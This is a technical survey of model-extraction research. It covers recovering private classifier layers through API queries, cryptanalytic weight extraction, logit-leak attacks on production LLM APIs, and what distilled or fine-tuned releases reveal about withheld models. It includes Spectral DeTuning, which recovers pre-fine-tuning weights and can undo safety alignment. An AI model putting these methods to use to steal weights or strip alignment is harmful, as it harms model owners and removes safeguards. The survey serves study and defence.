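With a frozen encoder, the attack works as the algebra predicts, but the frozen oracles were too inaccurate to sell. They got 43% and 45% on MNLI, where guessing gets a third right. Their low accuracy may be partly due to the training, since the output layer had only three epochs at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, a rate chosen for fine-tuning a whole encoder. Frozen image encoders do much better. The face-recognition model and *Gecko*, both described earlier, reached over 95% accuracy. Exact recovery is therefore a more realistic threat to image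 classifiers of this kind than to the BERT classifiers in the experiment.

If the owner fine-tuned the encoder, the attacker's equations contain slightly wrong features. The higher the encoder's learning rate during fine-tuning, the less the copy agreed with the oracle. The copy's accuracy rose a little at first and then fell, presumably because mild fine-tuning improved the oracle before it changed the features very much. Queries beyond about twice the number of features helped little, because they can average out random errors but not the systematic difference between the public and private encoders.

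Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that 83% agreement on SST2 took 1,821 queries, compared with 67,349 in Krishna and colleagues' experiment. Their own later results weaken this comparison. When they trained a copy of a fine-tuned BERT-base oracle in the ordinary way on 1,536 Wikipedia sentences, it agreed with the oracle on 91.6% of SST2 inputs. The oracles and queries were not identical, but it seems that once fine-tuning has changed the encoder, solving equations with the public features works less well than ordinary training, even with few queries. On MNLI, neither approach worked with so few queries.

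The hybrid attack combines ordinary training with solving for the output layer. The attacker first trains a copy in the ordinary way, starting from the public encoder. This should bring the copy's encoder closer to the oracle's than the public one is. The attacker then discards the copy's output layer and solves for a new one, reusing the answers already collected. The researchers tried this on six encoders and three tasks, using 6,734 to 39,270 queries, which is 10% of the size of the owner's training set.

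They report that the hybrid was more accurate than the ordinary copy in 17 of 18 cases, although one of the 17 is a tie at the three decimals they print. The largest gains were 3 points in accuracy and 4 in agreement, and the average gain was about 0.7 points on each. With only two queries per feature, the hybrid usually did worse. For RoBERTa-base on the AG News topics, agreement fell from 91.7% to 81.9%. With so few queries, the equations barely outnumber the unknowns, so small errors in the features can distort the solution badly. The hybrid improves an already good copy with little extra effort, but it doesn't restore exact recovery.

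### Rounded probabilities and bare labels

The experiments used log-probabilities but did not test the effect of rounding. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expected rounding to be an effective defence but left the question to later work. The formula above gives some idea of the effect.

Suppose the API rounds probabilities to three decimals. A printed 0.400 means a probability between 0.3995 and 0.4005, so its logarithm is off by at most about 0.001. A printed 0.002 means a probability between 0.0015 and 0.0025, so its logarithm can be off by 0.29. A printed 0.000 has no logarithm and reveals only that the probability is below 0.0005. Rounding therefore hides much more when the oracle is confident. Where the probabilities are moderate, the errors should behave roughly like random noise, so four times as many queries would halve their effect. The attacker gets an approximate layer that improves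 with more queries, instead of an exact layer after 769 queries.

If the API returns only the top label, the equations become inequalities. An answer of "class 2" means that $(w_2-w_1)\cdot h(x)+(b_2-b_1)\geq 0$, and that the same inequality holds with class 3 in place of class 1. Each label rules out some candidate layers, but no number of labels can determine the overall scale, since doubling $W$ and $b$ changes the probabilities but not the labels. Withholding probabilities therefore prevents exact recovery, but an attacker can still copy the oracle's labels faithfully without knowing the scale.

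### How much is private in common designs

A frozen encoder with a new output layer is the extreme case. The next table compares it with other ways of adapting a 12-layer, 768-wide model of about 110 million parameters to a task with three classes. The last column gives the minimum number of queries for exact recovery, which is the number of private parameters that outputs could reveal divided by the two numbers in each answer. With fewer queries, the answers would generally fit infinitely many sets of weights.

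| What the owner trained | Private parameters | Share of the model | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 2,307 | 0.002% | 769 |
| Rank-8 LoRA adapter on the query and value matrices | 294,912 | 0.27% | about 147,000 |
| The top encoder layer | about 7.1 million | 6.4% | about 3.5 million |
| Everything | about 110 million | 100% | about 55 million |

Owners often put LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices in each attention layer. Each of these matrices is 768 by 768. At rank 8, the adapter for one matrix consists of a 768 by 8 matrix $B$ and an 8 by 768 matrix $A$, which together have 12,288 entries, so 24 such pairs have 294,912. An attacker cannot recover $B$ and $A$ themselves from outputs, because $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ have the same product as $B$ and $A$ for any invertible 8 by 8 matrix $G$. This reduces the number of unknowns by 64 per pair, which hardly changes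 the total.

The adapter is only 128 times larger than the output layer, but the equations for recovering it are no longer linear, because its effect passes through the attention mechanism and all the later layers. Nothing guarantees that 147,000 queries would determine the adapter, or that an attacker could find the solution if they did. The practical approach is to fit a new adapter by gradient descent, as in the StolenLoRA experiments.

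The minimum number of queries also depends heavily on how many independent numbers each answer contains. A language model of the same width that returned all its logits would give up to 768 per query. By the same count, 382 queries could in principle be enough to recover the adapter.

Even a full fine-tune may contain less information than its size suggests. In *BitDelta* (2024), Liu, Xiao and colleagues compressed the weight difference $\Delta$ to one bit per entry. They kept the sign of each entry and gave each matrix a single scale factor:

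$$\Delta\approx\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\Delta),\qquad \alpha=\text{mean of }|\Delta_{ij}|$$

The entries 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, for example, become 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. The researchers then adjusted the scale factors so that the compressed model's outputs matched those of the original. Models of up to 70 billion parameters lost little quality. If this also held for the 110-million-parameter model above, its private part would shrink from 220 megabytes at 16 bits per entry to about 14 megabytes.

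An attacker can't use this compression directly, because it requires both sets of weights. Learning 110 million arbitrary signs, or about 14 megabytes, through an API would also take many queries. If each answer contains two independent 16-bit numbers, the attacker needs at least 3.4 million answers. If each answer gives only the top label of three classes, it carries at most 1.6 bits, and the minimum rises to about 69 million answers. Many of the signs probably matter very little, so a useful copy needs far fewer queries, as Krishna and colleagues' copies of BERT showed.

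Even a few private weights can also be hard to recover if they rarely affect the output. Suppose the owner adds a single neuron that responds only to one particular sentence. It has a few hundred weights, but an attacker who never sends that sentence learns nothing about them. The networks that Jagielski and colleagues proved impractical to extract are similarly active only in a tiny part of the input space. The number of private parameters therefore indicates how hard they are to recover only if all of them affect the output on ordinary queries.

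### The final layer of production language models

An attacker with no public weights to start from can still recover some of a language model's final layer, though not exactly. For under $20 in queries, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage, up to the change of basis explained in the first section.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) reports that the attack relied on the API offering both the log-probabilities of the top tokens and a "logit bias" setting, which lets customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. With both, someone can reconstruct the scores of tokens that would normally stay hidden. After the disclosure, OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities the API returned.

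Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently used the same property of the final layer. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. Carlini and colleagues had measured this width but withheld it. Finlayson and colleagues also noticed that a model can be identified from its logits, because they all lie in a small space that depends on the final matrix and differs from model to model.

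This helps someone looking for an oracle's base. An adapter on the query and value matrices leaves the final matrix unchanged, so the oracle's logits stay in the same space as the public base's logits. A single complete logit vector would then suffice to check a candidate, because a vector from a model with another final matrix would practically never fall in that space. The test needs nearly complete logits, which providers no longer return. It also fails if the owner has retrained the final matrix.

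### Recovering a network with nothing public

Since 2020, cryptographers have developed attacks that treat a network's weights like a secret key and recover the entire network from its outputs. The recovered weights can be accurate to many decimal places. These attacks show how much work exact recovery takes when no part of the network is public.

A ReLU network is linear except where some neuron switches on or off. The attacker moves along a line through the input space and checks whether the output at the midpoint of a segment is the average of the outputs at its ends. If it isn't, the segment contains a bend, and repeated halving locates it. The change in slope at the bend reveals the ratio of the neuron's incoming weights, but not their scale. For the neuron in the first section, with incoming weights 2 and −1, bias 1 and outgoing weight 3, the slope jumps from (0, 0) to (6, −3), which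 gives the ratio 2 to −1. After recovering all the neurons in the first layer, the attacker computes that layer's outputs and moves on to the next.

The original attack took about 3 million queries to recover a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters, with errors of around $2^{-25}$. It measured slopes by moving the input in steps of about $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, so it needed outputs precise enough to show the effect. Canales-Martínez and colleagues, who recovered a 1.2-million-parameter image classifier, also assume that the attacker can change the input by arbitrarily small amounts and measure the effect with arbitrarily high precision. Standard 64-bit arithmetic was enough for their network, but they expect that much deeper networks may need higher precision, because rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer.

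Rounding the output stops the original attack with almost no loss of accuracy, as Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student project at MIT. They rounded outputs to a step of $2^{1-N}$. The attack worked in 8 of 9 trials with $N=64$ and in none with $N=32$, where rounding added an average relative error of only about $10^{-10}$ to the output. They then wrote an attack that takes the largest possible steps between two bends, which makes the output change by many times the rounding step. It succeeded in all six trials at $N=20$, in five at $N=18$ and in one at $N=16$. Their networks had only 10 or 20 hidden neurons, and they counted a relative error below 50% as success, so this is weak evidence about larger models. The rounding step at $N=18$ is also below 0.00001, far finer than three or four printed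 decimals.

The grey-box attack on an output layer doesn't have to measure tiny differences between nearly equal outputs, because its queries are whole sentences whose features differ substantially. Rounding the outputs enough to defeat the cryptanalytic attacks could therefore leave a private output layer on a public encoder poorly protected.

### Unknown architectures and bare labels

Two papers from 2026 relax other assumptions. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recover both the design and the weights of a convolutional network in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. Each neuron takes input from only a small square of the image, so its recovered weight vector is zero everywhere else. The size of the square gives the kernel size, the distance between neighbouring squares gives the stride, and squares cut off at the border indicate zero padding. They use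 features like these to determine the type and settings of each layer.

The attack recovered every tested architecture exactly. For a small network with two convolutional layers, the complete attack took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. It used about 214,000 of those queries to identify the architecture and reused them to recover the weights, so finding an unknown design did not add much work for these networks. However, the networks were tiny, and the attack assumes ReLU activations, arbitrary numerical inputs and 64-bit arithmetic.

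The attack in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) needs only the top label. It looks for inputs that lie on the border between two labels and also at a point where some neuron switches on or off. Because the attacker sees no scores, they must adjust the input very finely to find the border. For the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s, this took 12.7 hours and about 2.1 billion queries, roughly 13 times as many as an earlier attack that used raw outputs (about 164 million). The label-only attack still recovered the weights of those layers with errors of at most about $2^{-36}$.

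Ordinary APIs don't accept the inputs that these attacks require. Photographs usually have 256 brightness levels per colour, so the smallest change is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, hundreds of times larger than the steps in the original attack. A text model accepts only tokens, so an attacker can't change its input by less than one token.

### An isolated block of Qwen3-0.6B

Most current language models don't use plain ReLU layers. Shi and Fu attacked a "gated" block, which is found in every layer of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each hidden neuron computes two weighted sums of the input, a gate $g$ and a value $u$, and outputs $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $\sigma$ is the smooth function SiLU. The output has no sharp bends, so the ReLU attacks don't apply.

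Shi and Fu instead send each input $x$ together with its negative, $-x$, which reverses the signs of both $g$ and $u$. Since $\sigma(g)-\sigma(-g)=g$, the two responses of one neuron average to $\tfrac12 gu$, and half their difference is $\tfrac12 gu\tanh(g/2)$. The half-difference stays the same if the gate's weights change sign, so the attacker can use it to find their size before knowing their sign, and then use the average to find the sign. They get the directions of the gate weights from the curvature of the output, which they estimate by making small changes to the input.

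The test used six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, so the recovered weights could be checked against the real ones. The reconstruction covered all 1,024 inputs of each block and 128 of its 1,024 outputs. In 64-bit arithmetic, the median error of the reconstructed block was between 0.000004% and 0.0009%. Between 84% and 97% of the recovered weights were within one rounding step of the stored values, so even here the copy was not exact in every digit.

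Language models normally run at lower precision. Shi and Fu attacked a block running in BF16, the 16-bit format in which Qwen stores its weights, in a test that covered only 192 inputs. The median error was 4.6%, and only 2.19% of the recovered weights matched exactly. The rounding inside the block did more damage than rounding just the final output to 32 bits, which gave a 0.8% error in a separate test. The tests differ in some settings, so they don't measure precisely how much each kind of rounding matters.

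The attacks used 9.9 to 28.5 million queries to the isolated block. At 10 to 100 milliseconds each, these would take between 27 hours and 33 days. But no chatbot API lets customers feed numbers directly into a middle layer and read what comes out. Shi and Fu say that working out a block's response from the model's final output remains unsolved.

A public base might solve part of that problem. If the owner changed only one block, the attacker could compute what enters it by running the unchanged earlier layers. They would still have to infer the block's output through all the later layers. They could also use only block inputs that some text produces, which generally wouldn't include both $x$ and $-x$. Shi and Fu didn't test this case.

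### When exact recovery works

The attacks differ mainly in the access they need, which the table sets beside the number of queries.

| Target | What the attacker sends | What the attacker sees | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer on a frozen public BERT-base (Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues) | Ordinary text | Unrounded log-probabilities | 769 to 1,536 |
| Digit classifier with 100,000 parameters (the 2020 attack, as reported by Noman and colleagues) | Any numbers | 64-bit outputs | About 3 million |
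| Small convolutional network of unknown design (Liu, Ma and colleagues) | Any numbers | 64-bit outputs | About 1.5 million |
| Convolutional layers of LeNet-5 (Chen, Tang and colleagues) | Any numbers | Top label | About 2.1 billion |
| One block of Qwen3-0.6B (Shi and Fu) | Any numbers, fed directly into the block | The block's outputs, at 64 bits for the best results | 9.9 to 28.5 million |

Only the first of these attacks works with the input a text API normally accepts. The attacker must have identified the right encoder, the owner must have left it unchanged, and the private part must be a single linear layer at the end. The API must also return a score for every class with little rounding. Under these conditions, the attacker obtains a layer functionally equivalent to the private one, using about as many queries as there are features.

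Fine-tuning the encoder breaks the second condition, and this is normal practice for BERT because it makes the model much more accurate. Adapters also break the second condition, since they change the features even though the base weights stay fixed. A head with its own hidden layer breaks the third condition because the equations are no longer linear. Returning only the top label or rounding coarsely breaks the last condition, though the attacker may still get a layer that gives nearly the same labels.

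Owners can also break the conditions without intending to. The attacker's features are exact only if the oracle receives the same text or picture that the attacker sent. A provider that adds hidden instructions to each prompt, or resizes pictures in its own way, introduces an error into every equation. Small differences may do no more harm than rounding, but a hidden prompt could change the features completely. The attacker can check for this simply by solving the equations with one set of queries and predicting the oracle's probabilities on another. If the predictions are off by more than rounding can explain, at least one of the conditions doesn't hold.

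## What do published descendants reveal about the weights and design of an unreleased model?

A developer may keep an original model private and publish something related to it, such as a smaller version, a distilled student or several specialised fine-tunes. Some of these releases disclose little more than a vocabulary, while others contain most of the original's weights.

### What the public had of GPT-2 in 2019

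Jagielski and colleagues cite GPT-2 as their example of a model with a public distilled version. OpenAI held back the largest size of GPT-2 for nine months, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists what the company published in the meantime.

| Month in 2019 | Weights released | Also released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
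| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

GPT-2 is an imperfect example of distillation because OpenAI trained its four sizes separately, rather than distilling the smaller ones from the largest. The company Hugging Face did release a distilled GPT-2, but its teacher was the 124-million-parameter version, which was already public. According to Hugging Face's model card, *DistilGPT2*, the student has 82 million parameters and uses GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It predicts text less well than its teacher, with a perplexity of 21.1 against 16.3 on a standard test (lower is better). The teacher would have revealed more about the withheld model than this student.

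The smaller GPT-2 models were more useful to someone who wanted to build a model like the largest one, because they supplied the tokenizer and a working layer design that a replicator could make deeper and wider. Solaiman and colleagues concede that OpenAI could no longer rely on obscurity once it had described GPT-2 and released the small version, because motivated people could replicate the rest. The May release also included text generated by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, six months before its weights came out, so someone could have trained a student model on that text without querying the larger model.

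Students at two universities replicated GPT-2 that year. One, at the Technical University of Munich, decided not to publish the result. A group at Brown University published its weights in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter model but not the 1.5-billion-parameter one, so they set out to replicate the larger model for others to build on. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* puts the training cost at about $50,000 in cloud computing.

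OpenAI called the Brown model "similar" to GPT-2, and it was probably similar enough for someone who wanted a text generator of that size. But the replica started from its own random weights, so its neurons are in a different order from GPT-2's and had different training histories. An outsider could not use it to work out the value of any particular weight in OpenAI's model, and nothing else public made that possible until November.

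### What a tokenizer and an embedding table give away

A tokenizer can reveal something about training data. GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one. The published file lists the merges in order, so each merge shows that the chosen pair was, at that point, at least as common in the tokenizer's training text as every other pair.

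Take an invented example. Suppose "t" followed by "h" accounts for 3.5% of neighbouring letters in English and 0.5% in German, while "c" followed by "h" accounts for 0.6% in English and 2.7% in German. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "ch", and a share $g$ of the text was German and the rest English, then

$$3.5(1-g)+0.5g\;\geq\;0.6(1-g)+2.7g$$

so at most 57% of the text was German. Other merges give other limits, some from above and some from below, and a tokenizer with tens of thousands of merges gives a great many of them. Hayase and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2024 to estimate the mixture of languages and sources behind published tokenizers. The estimate is for the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model.

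The embedding table gives some information about the model's training text. Each row is the vector that the model uses when a particular token appears in the input. In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, or about 31% of all the parameters. If the model has a separate table for its output, the input vector of a token that never occurs in training depends roughly on its random starting values and the training settings alone. Vectors of unusual length (norm) can therefore mark tokens that were common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model.

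Researchers can do this kind of reading on any open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025. Applying the result to a closed model requires assuming that the developer trained both models on similar text. A shared tokenizer makes this more plausible but doesn't establish it, because a developer can keep the same tokenizer while changing the training data. Google says it built its open Gemma models from the same research and technology as its closed Gemini models. This is a reason to expect similar design choices, but not to conclude that any Gemma model contains Gemini weights or that Gemini has the same number of layers or width.

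### Students that start from their teacher's weights

Many developers copy part of the teacher into the student before distillation begins. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) built a student with six layers, half of BERT-base's 12, and the same width of 768. They initialized the six layers with the weights of every second BERT layer. *On the Effectiveness of Compact Biomedical Transformers* (2022) uses the same method and adds that the student copies the teacher's embeddings, and that this copying requires both models to have the same width.

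Practically all of DistilBERT's initial parameters were copied from BERT-base, and they make up about 60% of BERT-base's roughly 110 million parameters. Six of BERT-base's layers hold about 42 million parameters and its embeddings about 24 million, which together account for DistilBERT's 66 million.

Training then changed them. Sanh and colleagues trained the student on BERT's training text for about 90 hours, using eight graphics processors. The student had to simultaneously match the teacher's probabilities, predict hidden words, and produce internal vectors pointing in the same direction as the teacher's. The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time and measured how much the score fell on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks on which DistilBERT scored 77.0 and BERT 79.5.

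| Ingredient removed | Change in GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Copied weights (random start instead) | −3.69 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | −2.96 |
| Matching the direction of its internal vectors | −1.46 |
| Predicting hidden words | −0.31 |

The copied weights mattered more than any of the training objectives, so developers who want a good small model have a strong reason to copy the teacher's weights. *How to Distill your BERT* (2023) lists copying the teacher's layers as one of three common ways to start, along with using a student that someone else has already distilled and running a general distillation first.

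BERT was already public, so DistilBERT revealed nothing secret about its weights. If the teacher had been private, releasing a student made the same way would have published an approximate copy of the teacher's embeddings and half its layers. It's unclear how close the copy would be, because Sanh and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved during training. Each student layer also replaces about two teacher layers, so training would tend to change it. But the lineage tests described earlier could still match Llemma to Llama 2 after training on another 750 billion tokens, so the copied layers would probably remain recognisable.

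A student like this would also help with attacks on a language model's final layer, which recover the layer's matrix only up to an unknown change of basis $G$. GPT-2 and BERT use a single table for both input and output, so their embedding table is also their final matrix. If a student starts from the teacher's table and training keeps its internal vectors aligned with the teacher's, the two models use roughly the same basis. The attacker could then choose the $G$ that brings the recovered matrix closest to the student's. This is an inference from how developers make such students, and it would fail if the student's table had moved far from the original.

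Pruning can pass on parts of the layers that remain. For models such as NVIDIA's Minitron, the developer scores the teacher's neurons by how much they contribute, deletes the weakest, and then trains the smaller model by distillation. Before distillation starts, each matrix in the student is the teacher's matrix with some rows and columns missing. If the developer keeps three quarters of the rows and three quarters of the columns, 9/16 of the entries remain, or about 56%. These are the entries the developer judged most important. An outsider wouldn't know which rows and columns are missing, but this matters less than it may seem, because the order of neurons is arbitrary.

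A student trained only on its teacher's outputs inherits none of the teacher's weights, however well it imitates the teacher. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "distilled" how much of the teacher's weights a release contains. The next section covers the behaviour and memorised text that a student may inherit. The next table compares the main kinds of release, and where the original model is private, the entries are inferences from how developers usually make such releases.

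| Published relative | Tokenizer | Embeddings | Layer design | Weights of the unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sibling, trained separately | Usually the same | Its own | Same kind of layer, different size | None |
| Student trained on outputs alone | May differ | Its own | May differ | None |
| Student started from teacher layers | Same | Copied, then retrained | Same width, fewer layers | Some layers, approximately |
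| Pruned and distilled student | Same | Cut down, then retrained | Narrower or shallower | Parts of many matrices, approximately |
| One LoRA fine-tune, merged | Same | Usually exact | Exact | Exact wherever there was no adapter |
| One full fine-tune | Usually the same | Slightly changed | Exact | All, approximately |

### Recovering an unreleased base from several fine-tunes

A single fine-tune published with its LoRA adapter merged in reveals the base model's weights in every matrix that had no adapter. In Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, adapters on the attention matrices change only about a fifth of the weights. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) introduces Spectral DeTuning, a method for recovering the original values of those weights from several fine-tunes of the same base.

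For one matrix, write the $n$ published versions as

$$W_i = W + M_i,\qquad \text{rank}\,M_i\leq r$$

where $W$ is the unreleased matrix and $M_i$ is the merged adapter. The attacker has the $W_i$ but neither $W$ nor the $M_i$, and looks for a single $W$ that leaves a low-rank remainder in every version. The method needs no queries and no training data. It treats each matrix separately:

1. Take the average of all the $W_i$ as a first guess $W^*$.
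2. For each version, compute $W_i-W^*$ and replace it with the closest matrix of rank $r$. A singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces in order of size, gives the answer directly: keep the $r$ largest pieces. Call the result $M_i^*$.
3. Set $W^*$ to the average of the $W_i-M_i^*$.
4. Repeat the last two steps, 300 times for the image models and 1,000 times for Mistral.

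Large ranks made the process slow and unreliable, so Horwitz and colleagues start with rank 1 and double it whenever progress stalls. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, this raised the share of matrices recovered with a squared error of at most $10^{-16}$ from under 40% to over 95%.

The attacker doesn't need to know the ranks in advance. Subtracting one version from another cancels $W$, and the rank of the difference is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. If three versions give differences of rank 40, 40 and 64, the adapters have ranks 8, 32 and 32. This estimate was correct in all of the hundreds of combinations tested. Subtraction also identifies a model that doesn't belong to the family. When the researchers included a model built on Stable Diffusion 1.4 among fine-tunes of version 1.5, its differences from the others had full rank.

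They tested the method on a vision transformer (ViT), on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with adapters that users had posted to an online marketplace, and on Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned Mistral first by supervised training (SFT) on conversations, then by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers. They give their results as logarithms of squared errors, which the next table converts into a typical error per weight.

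| Model | Fine-tunes | Rank | One fine-tune as the guess | Average of the fine-tunes | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | 16 | $5\times10^{-3}$ | $2\times10^{-3}$ | $1\times10^{-8}$ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 32 | $3\times10^{-4}$ | $2\times10^{-4}$ | $1\times10^{-9}$ |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 12 | 64 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $6\times10^{-9}$ |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 8 | 64 | $1\times10^{-5}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$ | $9\times10^{-12}$ |

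The recovered models also behaved like the originals. Images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion differed from the original's by 0.514 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, while those from the recovered model differed by only 0.009. The recovered Mistral gave answers very close to those of the model before fine-tuning, though results varied widely for the SFT version. Recovering all of Mistral took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

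The number of fine-tunes needed depends on the model, and the weight error doesn't predict it well. Mistral after DPO had the smallest errors in the table, but its text matched the original's only once the attacker had eight fine-tunes, because those fine-tunes were already so close to the target.

The method can fail at higher ranks. In two tests on ViT, both labelled as using five fine-tunes, the squared error was about $10^{-15}$ or $10^{-16}$ at rank 8. At rank 32 it was about $10^{-5}$ in one test, no better than using one of the fine-tunes as the estimate, and $10^{-10}$ in the other. With six Stable Diffusion adapters of mixed ranks, from 8 to 100, the attack still worked, but the visible difference rose from 0.009 to 0.073.

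The precision of the published files could matter even more. Many developers store weights in 16-bit formats. In one of these, bfloat16, rounding can shift a weight of about 0.01 by up to 0.00003. That is close to the size of the whole change that SFT made to a typical Mistral weight, and thousands of times larger than the errors in the table, so the merged matrices in these tests must have had much higher precision. Rounding a merged model to 16 bits adds an error that isn't low-rank, and Horwitz and colleagues don't test this case.

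### Why two fine-tunes are not enough

Counting equations alone suggests that two fine-tunes should be enough to recover the base matrix $W$. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with adapters of rank 64, as in Mistral's attention layers, the two published matrices give about 33.6 million equations. A $d$ by $k$ matrix of rank $r$ has $r(d+k-r)$ free parameters, so each adapter has 520,192. The unknowns are these roughly 1 million adapter parameters and the 16.8 million entries of $W$. That makes 17.8 million unknowns, a little over half the number of equations.

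Most of those equations repeat one another. Once the attacker chooses $M_1$, the first published matrix fixes $W$, and the only remaining condition is

$$M_1-M_2=W_1-W_2$$

The right-hand side has 16.8 million entries, but it normally has rank $2r$ and so contains only $2r(d+k-2r)=1{,}032{,}192$ independent numbers. The two adapters together contain $2r(d+k-r)=1{,}040{,}384$. The attacker is therefore missing $2r^2=8{,}192$ numbers, and every choice of values for them gives another base that fits both published models perfectly.

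A small invented case makes this visible. Let the matrices be 4 by 4 and the adapters have rank 1, which gives 32 equations for 30 unknowns. The two published matrices are zero except in the top left corner:

$$W_1:\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad W_2:\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The true base could be zero everywhere, since each published matrix then differs from it by a matrix of rank 1. But either of these corners would fit equally well:

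$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting either of them from $W_1$ or $W_2$ also leaves a rank-1 matrix. They belong to a family with two free parameters, as $2r^2$ predicts, and the published matrices give no reason to choose zero over the other members.

A third fine-tune can remove the ambiguity. Suppose $W_3$ is zero except for a 1 in the third diagonal entry. It differs from the zero matrix by rank 1 but from each of the two alternatives by rank 3, which rules them out. In general, suppose $W+N$ fits all three fine-tunes as well as $W$ does. For each pair of fine-tunes $i$ and $j$, the columns of $N$ must then be combinations of the columns of $M_i$ and $M_j$. If the adapters change the matrix in unrelated directions, only $N=0$ meets all three conditions.

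Three exact fine-tunes are enough in principle, provided that the adapters don't overlap and $3r$, three times their rank, is no larger than the matrix's width. The experiments used between 5 and 12, probably in part because the search alternates between two steps and can stall before it reaches the answer. ViT's matrices are 768 wide, so five adapters of rank 32 leave plenty of room for a unique solution, and the method seems to have failed at that rank because the search didn't find it. Horwitz and colleagues also expect later methods to need fewer fine-tunes.

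### Shared training and full fine-tunes

The attack recovers the weights that the published versions share, which may not be those of the pretrained model. Suppose a developer aligns its base once, which changes $W$ to $W+C$, and then trains several specialised versions from there with LoRA. Every published matrix is $W+C+M_i$, and the low-rank remainders are smallest when the guess is $W+C$, so the attacker recovers the aligned model. In the Mistral experiment, each version had its own alignment run, so what they shared was the model before alignment. Horwitz and colleagues present the attack as a way to undo safety training, but it does so only if the versions branched off before that training.

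In February 2024, the researchers knew of no developer that had published several versions of a foundation model aligned with LoRA. They tested the attack only on public base models, which let them measure its errors. Their work is therefore more a warning about this way of releasing models than a report of a real case. A developer who releases models this way can't take the weights back once people have downloaded them.

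Ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, doesn't produce low-rank changes. In *PHLoRA*, Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025) compared the base and fully fine-tuned weights of three of Amazon's Nova models. They measured how much of the difference's "energy", the sum of its squared singular values, lies in its largest directions. A rank-32 LoRA adapter has all its energy in 32 directions. In the full fine-tunes, the top 32 directions held 35% to 44% of the energy, and even the top 512 held only 68% to 78%.

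The missing energy hardly affected performance. Vasani and colleagues kept only the top 32 directions, added them back to the base, and got results close to the full fine-tune on most tasks. Nova Pro, for example, scored 87.96% instead of 89.38% on questions about financial tables, and 70.0% instead of 69.4% on medical exam questions. *BitDelta* found something similar when it reduced weight differences to their signs. But an attacker who wants the exact base needs the difference itself to be low-rank, not just to have a low-rank approximation that works as well. Even if the attacker could subtract the correct top 32 directions from a full fine-tune, the typical error per weight would still be 75% to 81% of its original size.

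If the fine-tuning changes are not low-rank, the attacker can still estimate the original weights by averaging the published versions. Averaging $n$ versions divides the squared error by $n$ if their changes are unrelated. In Horwitz and colleagues' tests, averaging divided it by about 4 for the five ViT models and the five Stable Diffusion models, by about 7 for the eight DPO models, and by only about 4 for the twelve SFT models. The SFT models were trained on overlapping samples of one dataset, so their weights probably moved partly in the same direction, and averaging can't remove that shared change. However, the DPO models also shared data and showed less of this effect. With full fine-tunes, an attacker would need a hundred independently trained versions to cut the typical error by a factor of ten.

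## What does a distilled model reveal about its teacher's behaviour and training data?

A student trained only on its teacher's outputs can reveal only what those outputs passed on to it. An attacker who downloads such a student can study it freely, but has to work out which of its behaviours come from the private teacher and which it would have had without that teacher.

### How closely a student matches its teacher

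*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studied distillation under much better conditions than an attacker has. The student had the same architecture as the teacher, and the researchers could see all of the teacher's probabilities and train for as long as they liked.

In an easy test, the teacher was a LeNet-5 network trained on 200 handwritten digits. Given enough pictures, a student with the same architecture learned to give the teacher's label for over 99% of test digits. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was harder. A ResNet-56 student and its ResNet-56 teacher agreed on fewer than 80% of test pictures, even with the largest supply of extra artificial pictures. When the training set was small, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it can't have copied all of the teacher's mistakes. Adding pictures made the student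 agree with the teacher more often but lowered its accuracy.

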